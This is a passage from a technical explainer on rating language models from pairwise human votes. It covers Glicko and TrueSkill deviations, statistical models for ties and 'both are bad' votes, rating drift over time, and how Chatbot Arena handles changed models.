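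Glicko and TrueSkill assume that one number can describe each model's strength, which is only approximately true. A model may do better against one kind of opponent than its rating predicts. If the schedule often pairs it with such opponents, its rating drifts toward its results against them, and its deviation still shrinks. Inverse-probability weights at least hold constant the mix of opponents that the rating refers to.

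*E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand emotion, uses TrueSkill means and deviations to choose which pairs of samples to compare next. After a while, a joint fit to all the judgments replaces these estimates and produces the published scores. The order of the comparisons therefore has no effect on the final calculation, though it still affects which pairs are compared.

### What a deviation adds to a Bradley-Terry fit

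A Bradley-Terry fit comes with standard errors, and a leaderboard could subtract three of them from each rating without adopting Glicko or TrueSkill. What a Bayesian deviation adds is the prior, and a running figure that can guide the schedule while votes arrive. The value of both depends on how many votes a model already has. The table shows how many points Glicko's prior takes off a model's rating when the calculation is exact, for opponents with known ratings of 1,500:

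| Battles | Pull on a model that wins 60% | Pull on a model that wins 90% | RD after even battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 72 | 105 |
| 20 | 3 | 42 | 76 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 11 |

If a model has ordinary results, the prior pulls its rating only slightly even after only 10 battles, and by far less than the rating's uncertainty. The pull is large for streaks, where a plain fit does worst. When a model has only a few dozen votes, its deviation limits extreme ratings and shows that it needs more battles, and a conservative score keeps it from topping the list by luck. Vote counts this low occur on new benchmarks with expensive judges and on leaderboards that split their votes among many languages and subjects.

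After a thousand battles, the prior changes a model's rating by at most a point, and the next win raises it by a third of a point. Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes, so the ratings on its main text list would be almost the same with or without a prior. The rating deviation would be most useful to Arena in the days before a model is listed, when the site decides how many battles to give it and against which opponents.

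## Draws and ties

In about a third of Chatbot Arena's recorded battles, the voter declared a tie or pressed the "both are bad" button instead of naming a winner. A leaderboard that uses the Bradley-Terry model has to drop these votes, split them between the two AI models, or switch to a statistical model that predicts ties. The choice changes the size of the rating gaps and the width of the intervals, but it rarely changes the order of the AI models.

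### How often voters name no winner

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,795,852 battles from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters declared a tie in 18.7% of them and called both answers bad in another 17.0%, so 35.7% had no winner. An earlier conference talk, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), also reported ties in over a third of the data. The paper of the same name (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reported ties in only 20.4% of 1,374,996 comparisons, probably because it left out the "both are bad" votes.

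The tie rate depends on which models are compared. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that 35% of votes between unrelated models had no winner, compared with 43% between two sizes of one model and 44% between two versions of one model. Ties are also more common when two models are close in strength. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% among Arena pairs with a near-even split of decisive votes, and a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its winning margin.

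These figures come from votes cast up to August 2024. The current share may differ, because Arena now also counts battles that cannot end in a tie.

### Dropping ties or counting half wins

The simplest treatment is to drop ties, as *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) does in its release of 6,858 votes on websites built by AI models. It is more common to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena and Glicko do. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* does the same for the company's leaderboard. Chatbot Arena's early Elo code also gave each model 0.5 when the voter called both answers bad.

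Suppose models A and B meet in 1,200 battles, of which A wins 440, B wins 360, and 400 are ties. If the ties are dropped, A has won 55% of 800 battles, a lead of 35 rating points. If each tie counts as half a win, A has 640 wins out of 1,200, or 53.3%, and its lead is 23 points. When two models are close, counting ties as half wins multiplies the lead by roughly the share of decisive votes, here two thirds.

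On a leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win, a lead of 35 rating points means that the stronger model earns 55% of the available points, not that it wins 55% of battles. If a third of battles are ties, it wins about 38%, loses 28% and ties the rest.

Counting ties as half wins can also change the order of models with different tie rates. Suppose two models each win 60% of their decisive battles against opponents rated 1,500, but one ties 10% of the time and the other 50%. Their half-win rates are 59% and 55%, which give ratings of 1,563 and 1,535. If the ties are dropped, both get 1,570. With half wins, frequent ties move a model's rating toward its opponents' ratings, lowering it for a strong model and raising it for a weak one.

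### What half wins do to the standard error

The usual standard error for a rating assumes that every battle ends in a win or a loss. Between two equal models, the expected score is one half, so a win is half a point above it and a loss half a point below. The average squared distance is a quarter, which is the $p(1-p)$ in the Bradley-Terry standard error. A tie scores exactly one half and adds nothing to this spread. If a share $\tau$ of battles are ties, the average squared distance falls to $(1-\tau)/4$, and the true standard error is

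$$SE = \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

With a third of battles tied, the last factor is 0.82. After 1,000 battles the true standard error is 9.0 points, while the win-loss formula gives 11.0. Glicko's RD is also 11, because its update uses the same $E(1-E)$ whatever the results. Both methods therefore give intervals about 22% too wide. This error is conservative, but it leads a site to collect more votes than necessary. Without ties, a seven-point lead needs about 19,000 battles per model to reach 1.96 standard errors, and with a third of battles tied it needs about 12,600.

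If two models tie all hundred of their battles, the formula gives a standard error of 35 points, even though repeating the experiment would give the same result each time. Computing the standard error from the observed spread of the results, rather than the spread the formula assumes, corrects this overestimate.

### Rao-Kupper and Davidson

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes half wins as a heuristic and recommends models that give ties their own probability. Two such models, from the 1960s and 1970s, keep the Bradley-Terry strengths $\gamma_i$ and add one parameter for ties.

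P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's model (1967) adds a threshold. In each battle, the gap between the two performances is the gap between the ratings plus luck, and the voter declares a tie when that gap is too small to notice. With a threshold parameter $\theta \ge 1$, the probabilities are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \theta\gamma_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,\gamma_i\gamma_j}{(\gamma_i+\theta\gamma_j)(\theta\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}$$

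Two equally strong models tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$. A tie rate of one third between them gives $\theta = 2$, which corresponds to a threshold of 120 rating points on either side.

Roger Davidson's model (1970) has no threshold. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, with a parameter $\nu \ge 0$ that sets how common ties are:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j+\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j+\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}$$

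Two equally strong models tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so a tie rate of one third between them gives $\nu = 1$. If $\theta = 1$ or $\nu = 0$, ties have zero probability and the Bradley-Terry model remains.

The two tie models differ mainly in how quickly ties become rare as the rating gap grows. In the table, both have a tie rate of one third for equally rated AI models. The table also includes TrueSkill, which uses a threshold with normally distributed luck.

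| Rating lead | Ties under Rao-Kupper | Ties under Davidson | Ties under TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 31% | 32% | 31% |
| 200 | 25% | 30% | 26% |
| 400 | 12% | 22% | 13% |

The three predictions are practically the same for the closely ranked leading models on Arena's text list. They differ for lopsided pairs, but those pairs provide little information about close rankings.

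*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model separates whether a battle is a tie from who wins if it is not. The probability of winning a battle that is not tied follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The Rao-Kupper model does not separate the two, because its threshold affects both.

Davidson's model also explains why counting a tie as half a win works as well as it does. In the product of the probabilities of all the battle outcomes, each model's strength is raised to the power of its wins plus half its ties. The half-win totals and the overall number of ties therefore contain all the information in the votes that Davidson's model can use to estimate the ratings. If every pair meets equally often, it ranks the competitors in the same order as their half-win totals, but on a wider scale.

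The 1,200 battles between A and B show the differences in scale:

| Treatment | A's lead | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 35 | 12.3 | 2.8 |
| Half wins, win-loss formula | 23 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Half wins, observed spread | 23 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Rao-Kupper | 26 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Davidson | 35 | 12.3 | 2.8 |

The leads range from 23 to 35 points, but with a correct standard error, every row gives equally strong evidence that A is better. Only the method that counts ties as half wins and uses the win-loss formula for the standard error understates that evidence.

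*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recomputed Arena's margins with ties dropped, counted as half votes, and counted against one of the models. Including ties lowered the margins, so a sample size planned from decisive votes alone is too small. If a third of battles end in a tie, collecting 800 decisive votes takes 1,200 battles.

### TrueSkill's draw margin

Herbrich and colleagues built draws into TrueSkill from the start. A game is a draw when the two performances differ by less than a draw margin $\varepsilon$. Operators do not choose the margin directly. They set the draw rate $p$ that they expect between equally skilled players, and the margin follows from it:

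$$\varepsilon = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)\sqrt{2}\,\beta$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 4.17 and a draw rate of 10%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.74. The update for a win keeps its form, except that $t - \varepsilon/c$ replaces $t$, since the winner must now have been better by at least the margin. A draw has its own update. With $e = \varepsilon/c$,

$$v_{\text{draw}} = \frac{\phi(e+t)-\phi(e-t)}{\Phi(e-t)-\Phi(-e-t)}, \qquad w_{\text{draw}} = v_{\text{draw}}^2 + \frac{(e-t)\,\phi(e-t)+(e+t)\,\phi(e+t)}{\Phi(e-t)-\Phi(-e-t)}$$

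For a draw, $v_{\text{draw}}$ and $w_{\text{draw}}$ replace $v$ and $w$ in the formulas for the mean and the deviation, and both players use the same $w_{\text{draw}}$. A draw raises the lower mean and lowers the higher one.

When two newcomers meet, $t = 0$ and $c = 13.18$, so $e = 0.056$. A draw gives $v_{\text{draw}} = 0$ and $w_{\text{draw}} = 0.999$. Both means stay at 25, and both deviations fall from 8.33 to 6.46. A win moves the winner's mean to 29.4 and the loser's to 20.6, but lowers both deviations only to 7.17.

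| Result between two newcomers | Means afterwards | Both deviations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Win, 10% draw rate | 29.4 and 20.6 | 7.17 |
| Draw, 10% draw rate | 25 and 25 | 6.46 |
| Win, one-third draw rate | 29.9 and 20.1 | 7.12 |
| Draw, one-third draw rate | 25 and 25 | 6.48 |

The draw is more informative than the win because it confines the difference between the two performances to a narrow band. Before the game, that difference has a standard deviation of 13.2. A win shows only that it was greater than 0.74, which leaves a standard deviation of 7.8. A draw shows that it was between −0.74 and 0.74, which leaves 0.43. The standard deviation of each player's skill falls much less, because luck affects both performances and the other player's skill is unknown too. Even if the game revealed the exact difference in performance, the players' standard deviations would fall only to 6.455,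 so a draw reduces them almost as much as any single game could.

TrueSkill loses some of the information from the draw because it stores a separate belief for each player. After the draw, the two skills are probably close even though both are still uncertain. Under the model's assumptions, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 5.3, but the separate beliefs imply a standard deviation of 9.1. If a later game shows that one player is very strong, the other's mean does not move.

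A draw is even more informative when the opponent's rating is reliable. If a newcomer draws with an established model whose mean is 35 and whose deviation is 0.5, the newcomer's mean rises to 31.6 and its deviation falls to 4.8. A win would raise the mean to 35.6 but lower the deviation only to 5.7.

A tournament's results depend on what counts as a draw. Gould and colleagues scored their code-question tournament in two ways. The first counted accuracies within 0.05 of each other as a draw. The second passed or failed each model at an accuracy of 0.55, so 0.8 against 0.6 was a draw, since both passed. The 0.05 rule separated the models more clearly, because pass-or-fail scoring turned many real differences into draws.

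### Tie rates that differ between models

The Rao-Kupper model, the Davidson model and TrueSkill all use the same tie parameter for every pair, although the tie rate on Arena varies from pair to pair. Ameli and colleagues fitted the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to the 2024 battle log, which covered 129 language models and 3,455 pairs, and got errors of more than 10% on ties.

Giving every pair its own tie parameter would add 3,455 numbers to the fit, one for each pair of models. Ameli and colleagues instead proposed a factored tie model. It replaces the single threshold with a threshold $\eta_{ij}$ for each pair, built from $k$ adjustable numbers per model:

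$$\eta_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the list of adjustable numbers for model $i$, and $\phi_i$ is a list of fixed numbers taken from cosine waves. Each threshold is the sum of one contribution from each model in the pair. Ameli and colleagues rejected multiplying the contributions because a low value for one model would suppress ties in all of that model's pairs.

They measured the error as the typical gap between the predicted and the actual number of ties for a pair, giving more weight to pairs with more battles. They also trained each version on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest:

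| Rao-Kupper version | Parameters | Tie error on the data used for fitting | Tie error on held-out data | Error for all outcomes on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 52.8 |
| 10 numbers per model | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| 20 numbers per model | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 53.0 |

The two columns of tie errors are not comparable because the held-out set is much smaller. Ameli and colleagues report that the factored model reduces errors on ties by two orders of magnitude, but that figure is for the data the model was fitted to. On held-out data, the factored model halved the error on ties when it used ten numbers per AI model. With twenty, it did no better than a single threshold because it had started to fit noise.

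Ameli and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed across 30 versions of the three statistical models, including Bradley-Terry with ties dropped and with ties counted as half wins. The Kendall correlation between any two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was at least 0.96, so even the two most different rankings agreed on the order of about 98% of pairs. The top AI models kept their places in every version, and most of the movement was lower down. The largest changes came from adding a term for correlations between AI models, not from the treatment of ties.

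Bakshi and colleagues reached a similar result on the same log. They allowed related models to tie more often and to have more lopsided decisive votes. This improved predictions of held-out votes by only about 0.1%, almost entirely because of the tie terms, and changed no model's rating by more than 8 points.

The treatment of ties matters more when a company compares a new version of its model with the old one. Bakshi and colleagues found that, with ties dropped, the log-odds in votes between two versions were 1.37 times as large as the ratings predicted. With ties counted as half wins, the factor was only 1.19, because two versions tie unusually often and each tie is evidence that they are equal.

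### What a tie means

All these models assume that a tie means the voter found the two answers about equally good, but a voter on Arena may mean several things by a tie. On a math benchmark, a tie has an exact meaning. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* counts a tie when two models both solve a problem or both fail it, so the win rate, with each tie counted as half a win, depends only on the difference in their accuracy.

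Chen and colleagues model a "both are bad" vote as one in which neither answer meets the voter's minimum standard, even if one is much better than the other. In pairs of models whose versions never changed, they found that the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month while the share of ties stayed flat. The additional votes replaced decisive ones, which suggests that many of these voters would earlier have picked a winner.

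Counting "both are bad" votes as half wins shrinks the rating gap between unchanged models when these votes become more common. Throughout 2024, the stronger model in a pair won about 66.5% of decisive votes, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. If that rise cut the share of decisive votes from 70% to 56%, the stronger model's lead under half-win scoring would drop from 82 rating points to 65.

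There is no agreed way to treat "both are bad" votes. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) keeps win, loss, tie and "both are bad" as four separate outcomes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of 2025 votes, codes a tie as 0.5 and a "both are bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. In the forum thread *Human level representation?*, the user ehalit suggested counting a "both are bad" vote as a win for human intelligence against both models. This would add an acceptable human answer to the leaderboard as another competitor, but its rating would rise as voters became harder to please.

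A tie can also come from a voter who did not read the answers. When ties count as half a win, careless ties shrink every lead without adding noise, and a model such as Davidson's can absorb them in its tie parameter. Careless votes for a random side shrink the leads and add noise, and no treatment of ties removes them. A careless tie does more damage in TrueSkill than in a Bradley-Terry fit, because TrueSkill treats a tie as strong evidence that the two performances were nearly identical. Automated judges can also declare too many ties. *DIAL* (2026), a study of language models as judges, excluded StableLM 2 12B because it declared a tie more than half the time on all three datasets.

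On Arena, a tie also affects the next battle. According to LMArena (2025), about 30% of votes came from follow-up questions in the same session, for which the site draws two new models. After a decisive vote, both new models continue from the winning answer. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each continues from the previous answer on its own side, so the next battle compares two models that start from different conversations. After a "both are bad" vote, each also starts from an answer the voter rejected.

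When a battle starts from a direct chat with one model, Arena in effect drops ties, because a skipped vote does not count. In ordinary battles, it may count a tie as half a win for each model, which would put the two kinds of vote on different scales. If the users who skip would have declared a tie, A's lead in the 1,200-battle example would be 23 points from ordinary battles alone, 35 from direct-chat battles alone, and 29 from an equal mix. The terms that Arena added to its fit for direct-chat battles correct other biases and do not change the scale. Two equally strong models near the top could therefore get different ratings if one collected a larger share of its votes in direct-chat battles.

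## Ratings that change over time

A plain Bradley-Terry fit gives a vote from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, whereas Glicko, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill assume that strength changes in small random steps. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021), which proposes a rating system for programming contests, explains that without such steps, a system's uncertainty keeps shrinking until even a long run of surprising results barely moves the rating.

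The rating of a language model with frozen weights can change over time, even though the model does not improve or decline as a chess player does. Possible causes range from a new server setting to stricter voters. Whether a rating system should account for these changes depends on how large they are.

### How Glicko's RD grows

At the end of each rating period, Glicko enlarges every RD by the same rule, as Glickman restates it:

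$$RD_{\text{new}} = \min\!\left(\sqrt{RD^2 + c^2},\; 350\right)$$

The operator chooses the constant $c$, the standard deviation of the random step that a competitor's strength takes in one period. It is unrelated to the $c$ in TrueSkill's formulas. The steps are independent, so their variances add, and after $t$ periods without a battle the RD is $\sqrt{RD^2 + c^2 t}$. The rating does not change, because a step up is as likely as a step down. A cap on the RD keeps a long-absent competitor's rating from becoming more uncertain than a newcomer's.

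Suppose a leaderboard retires a model with an RD of 11 and brings it back after 12 monthly periods. Its RD will have grown to 20.5 if $c = 5$, or to 53 if $c = 15$. With $c = 5$, a win against an equal opponent moves its rating by 1.2 points, up from 0.35 before it was retired.

A rough way to set $c$ is to choose how long a typical player's rating should take to become uninformative. If an RD of 50 should return to 350 after 100 idle periods, $c$ is about 35. For his contest entry, Glickman instead rated chess players on 129 months of results, predicted the next three months' games, and adjusted the parameters to make those predictions as good as he could. The resulting monthly growth in uncertainty corresponds to a $c$ of about 18. The widely available implementation documented in R Documentation's *glicko* uses a default of 15, also roughly tuned on chess games.

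Even a $c$ of 18 points a month makes little difference to an uncertain rating. In Glickman's example tournament, it raises an RD of 47.5 to 50.9 and an RD of 120.7 to 122. It matters much more for a language model with thousands of votes, whose RD may be smaller than $c$.

### Volatility in Glicko-2

Glicko uses one constant, $c$, to set how fast every competitor's rating uncertainty grows over time. Glicko-2 gives each competitor its own value, called the volatility, and re-estimates it after every rating period. The usual starting volatility corresponds to 10.4 rating points per period.

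The estimate depends on how surprising the period was. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the old rating and the rating that the new results would give on their own. If the competitor behaves as the system expects, $\Delta^2$ should average about

$$RD^2 + d^2 + \text{volatility}^2,$$

where $d$ is the standard error of the period's battles. A much larger $\Delta^2$ raises the volatility, and a smaller one lowers it. A further constant, usually between 0.3 and 1.2, limits how fast the volatility may change. Glickman added this mechanism because a player's skill can surge suddenly, in which case the rating should follow quickly and the uncertainty should grow until the results become consistent again.

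A company causes such a jump when it replaces the model behind an unchanged name. For a model with 1,000 battles a month and an RD that has settled at 8.5, the strength implied by a month's results typically differs from the rating by about 17 points. If one month's results imply a strength 50 points below the rating, and the limiting constant is 0.5, the volatility rises only from 10.4 to 12.4. The rating falls by 33 points, compared with 30 if the volatility had stayed the same. Volatility has a larger effect when the unexpected results continue for several periods.

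Glickman's contest entry has a cruder but immediate rule. When a player's results are so good that chance would produce them less than 2.5% of the time, the system increases the player's RD and rates the month again. In an invented example, a player rated 2,075 with an RD of 120 scores five and a half points from six games against much higher-rated opponents. This raises the RD to 153, and the player ends the month at 2,330 instead of 2,265. The rule responds only to unusually good results, which suits improving young chess players. A leaderboard would also need a rule for unusually bad results, since a company's update can make a model worse.

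### TrueSkill's τ

TrueSkill adds a fixed amount $\tau^2$ to each player's variance before every game, a step that the update formulas given earlier leave out:

$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

Moserware's *The Math Behind TrueSkill* calls $\tau$ the "additive dynamics factor". Its usual value is a hundredth of the starting standard deviation, or 0.083, which is about 4 points on the Elo scale.

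In Glicko, the uncertainty in a player's rating grows with elapsed time, while in TrueSkill it grows with the number of games played. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* draws the same distinction and puts the programming sites Codeforces and TopCoder in the second group, because they add uncertainty only when a player takes part. Adding uncertainty per game is reasonable for people, who learn by competing. A language model does not learn from its leaderboard battles, yet TrueSkill's default $\tau$ implies that 10,000 of them could shift its skill by one starting deviation, about 400 points.

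Elo also implicitly assumes that strength changes over time. A $K$ of 32 is the best choice for a competitor whose strength shifts by about 16 points between battles, and a $K$ of 4 is best for one whose strength shifts by about 2 points.

### The cost of assuming drift that is not there

Suppose a model plays 1,000 battles a month against well-measured opponents of similar strength, so that each month's votes alone give a standard error $d$ of 11 points. The votes shrink the RD and the passage of time enlarges it. The two effects balance when

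$$\frac{1}{RD^2} = \frac{1}{RD^2 + c^2} + \frac{1}{d^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad RD^2 = \frac{c\sqrt{c^2 + 4d^2} - c^2}{2}.$$

With $c = 5$, the RD settles at 6.6 points and stays there however many months of votes arrive:

| Months of 1,000 battles | Standard error, static fit | RD, c = 5 | RD, c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
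| 12 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 9.3 |

A static fit reaches an RD of 6.6 after about 2,750 battles. Glicko with $c = 5$ never gets below that RD on this schedule because it discounts old votes. The latest month supplies 36% of the rating, and each earlier month counts 0.64 times as much as the month after it, so a month from a year ago supplies 0.2%.

If the model's strength is constant, that discounting discards useful evidence. The rating keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, while a static fit is typically within 3.2 points after a year and keeps improving. Two models that each have an RD of 6.6 need a lead of 18 points to reach 1.96 standard errors of the difference. The seven-point lead at the top of Arena's text list could therefore never reach 1.96 standard errors, although it would under a static fit with 19 months of votes.

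More votes per month lower the uncertainty floor. With 10,000 battles a month, it is 3.0 points for $c = 5$, compared with 1.0 for a static fit after a year. TrueSkill's default $\tau$ gives a much higher floor because it adds uncertainty with every battle. Against well-measured opponents, $\sigma$ settles at about 0.78, or roughly 37 rating points, which a static fit reaches after about 90 battles. A site with heavy traffic should therefore lower $\tau$ a great deal or set it to zero. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* also treats the growth of Glicko's RD as optional.

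A static fit adjusts slowly when a model's strength does change. Suppose a model's true rating drops by 50 points after ten months of 1,000 battles each. The static rating has fallen by 5 points one month later and by 12 after three months, while the Glicko rating with $c = 5$ has fallen by 18 and then 37. After those three months, the static rating is still 38 points too high but has a standard error of only 3 points, so its confidence interval excludes the true value by a wide margin.

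The length of the period also matters. A site that moves from monthly to daily updates and keeps $c = 5$ assumes 30 times as much variance over a month as before. It would have to lower $c$ to about 0.9 to keep the same assumption.

### Methods that revise past ratings

Glicko and TrueSkill are filters, which estimate a competitor's strength at each date from the results up to that date. Smoothing methods also use later results. If an opponent turns out to be stronger than it seemed, a smoother corrects the ratings of the models that played it, as a Bradley-Terry fit does. The smoother also corrects those models' ratings for past dates.

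Whole-History Rating, which Rémi Coulom published in 2008 for players of the board game Go, is the closest relative of the Bradley-Terry fit. Each competitor has a rating $R_i(t)$ for every date on which it played, and the method searches for the set of curves that maximizes

$$\sum_{b} \left[\, y_b \log p_b + (1 - y_b) \log (1 - p_b) \,\right] \;-\; \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \frac{\left(R_i(t_{k+1}) - R_i(t_k)\right)^2}{2c^2\,(t_{k+1} - t_k)}$$

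The left-hand sum is the usual log-likelihood, with $p_b$ now calculated from the two ratings on the day of the battle. The right-hand sum penalizes jumps in a model's rating between two dates, more heavily when the dates are close together. The constant $c$ has the same meaning as in Glicko. As $c$ approaches zero, the penalty forces every curve flat, so the plain Bradley-Terry fit is the special case of this smoother that assumes no drift.

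*TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) extends TrueSkill by giving each player a separate skill for each year, linked to the skills of the years before and after. The algorithm passes information forward and backward along the whole series. The paper applies it to the history of chess to compare players of different eras. Fang and colleagues describe the general dynamic Bradley-Terry model, which replaces each fixed strength with a function of time. One way to estimate that function is to repeat the ordinary fit at each date, giving less weight to battles further away in time.

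Smoothed ratings fluctuate less than filtered ones. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) compares the two on the football club Tottenham's league matches from 2011 to 2023. The filtered rating reacts more strongly to recent results and declines more sharply towards the end of one manager's tenure. For a model with 1,000 battles a month and $c = 5$, smoothing reduces the uncertainty in its rating for a month in the middle of a long record from 6.6 points to 5.2.

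A leaderboard ranks models by their ratings in the latest month, which has no later results to draw on. Smoothing can therefore improve the current ranking only by correcting the ratings of past opponents. It helps much more with charting how a model's rating has developed, or with testing whether its strength changed at all. New results can alter the entire history, so an exact update requires another pass over the record.

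### What can change when the weights do not

The weights behind a model's name may change over time. Chen and colleagues sorted the 129 models in Arena's 2023–24 battle log by whether their makers present them as unchanging. They treated 33 dated versions and 73 models with published weights as fixed. The other 23 names, which included undated names, consumer products and models that search the web, could refer to different models over time. About 30% of all battles involved at least one of these 23.

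A frozen model's answers can also change when its operator adjusts the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, the limit on answer length, or the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of such adjustments by looking at answer length. They found only small trends for several major versions, but this check would miss adjustments that didn't affect length.

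The prompts can also change. When Arena began counting votes from converted direct chats in May 2026, the share of long prompts, hard prompts and coding requests rose. Arena warned that the scores of models active in the spring might shift slightly. The voters can change too. In March 2026 Arena moved its video comparisons from a chat community, where anyone could vote on a result, to its own site, where only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

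The arrival of stronger competitors should not affect a model's rating. The rating curve predicts that a model will usually lose to one rated 300 points higher, so such a loss barely lowers its rating. The field did get much stronger. In the log that Chen and colleagues used, the average rating of the models in a month's battles rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1,067 in August 2024, and 80% of the appearances in August 2024 were by models rated above every model from May 2023.

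But that reasoning assumes the Bradley-Terry model is right, and Bakshi and colleagues found that it is wrong for closely related models, whose decisive votes are 1.37 times as lopsided on the log-odds scale as their ratings imply. Suppose a model rated 1,200 meets its successor, rated 1,250. Bradley-Terry predicts that the older model will get 43% of the votes, but with the factor of 1.37 it gets 40%. If half its battles are against the successor and half are against unrelated models rated 1,200, fitting Bradley-Terry to the results lowers its rating by about 9 points, even though the model hasn't changed.

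Counting ties as half wins can raise an old model's rating over time, because each tie pulls its rating towards the opponent's, and its opponents keep getting stronger.

### Evidence of drift in Arena's votes

Chen and colleagues compared 1,260,967 votes on the same pairs of frozen models in different months, so any trend had to come from the voters, the prompts or the platform. The rise in "both are bad" votes described earlier persisted in every check they made. It was 1.71 percentage points a month without controls and 1.63 after they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. For pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions, it was 1.41. Changes to the voting page did not explain the rise.

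The voters themselves had become stricter. Within identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one can cover several people, but people who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote.

In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by an estimated 0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Over the 7.4 months of data, the 95% interval for the total change is −1.9 to 1.9 percentage points. At a win rate of 66.5%, a change within that interval would shift a typical lead by at most about 15 rating points. The share fell by several percentage points in 2023, but there were few voters and few models that year.

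This is good evidence that leads between frozen models did not all shrink or grow together in 2024. It does not rule out the kind of drift Glicko assumes, where one model gains a few points while another loses a few, because such changes cancel in a pooled share. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that limit. They also checked 18 heavily voted models separately, but for "both are bad" votes rather than wins. After they subtracted the trend shared with other pairs, the average rise in those votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and four models kept a significant trend of their own.

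No published study appears to have measured drift by fitting a time-varying rating model to people's votes on language models. Chen and colleagues gave each model a single rating for the whole period. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) is about how to score ties, though it includes Glicko-2 and TrueSkill among its rating systems for such votes. Nobody has therefore established whether $c$ for a language model should be 0, 1 or 5 points a month.

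A researcher could choose $c$ with Glickman's method for chess, by rating the models on the votes up to one month, predicting the next month's votes, and seeing which $c$ predicts best. Doing this separately for frozen models and for names whose weights may change would show how much of the drift comes from changes in the models. The published weights of open models would also serve as fixed reference points, so a leaderboard could use $c = 0$ for them and a larger value for the rest.

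### How Arena handles change

Arena has no drift parameter. When it knows a model has changed, it treats the new version as a new competitor, as LMSYS did with the two 2023 versions of GPT-4. In March 2026 it added the date 7 February 2026 to the name of an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image and gave the undated name to the latest version. It also distinguishes models by who hosts them. In September 2025 it gave separate names to copies of the image model Seedream 4 that ran on another company's servers. In August 2026 it replaced the scores it had collected through an outside host for two versions of the image model Cosmos3 with scores from the models' native service.

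Listing a changed model under a new name raises the uncertainty only when the model changes. This avoids the permanent lower limit that $c$ sets on the RD, but the new entry starts with no votes. It works only if someone notices the change. If a company updates a model without announcing it, the static fit averages the old and new versions.

When a company shows a model's score before releasing it, Arena requires written confirmation that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has also marked a score as "preliminary" when its votes predate the model's public release, until enough new votes arrive. Arena explains that scores may move after launch as prompts and votes change, so the label allows for drift even when the model stays the same. The label also guards against companies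 releasing only their luckiest variant, which falls under strategic submission.

Arena has gone further for one model and discarded votes by date. It added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to its text, code, vision and document boards on 10 June 2026 and to its search board five days later. On 12 July it announced that the model's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards reflected only votes from 1 July onward. Arena gave no reason in the announcement and did not mention the text board, and nothing in the changelog indicates that it dropped the June votes there.

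A cutoff like this has the same effect as resetting Glicko's RD to 350 on 1 July. If a model had 2,000 votes before the cutoff and 1,000 after it, its standard error would rise from 6.3 to 11 points. A gradual discount would still give the June votes some weight. When the date of a change is known, a clean break is more accurate because the earlier votes describe a different situation.

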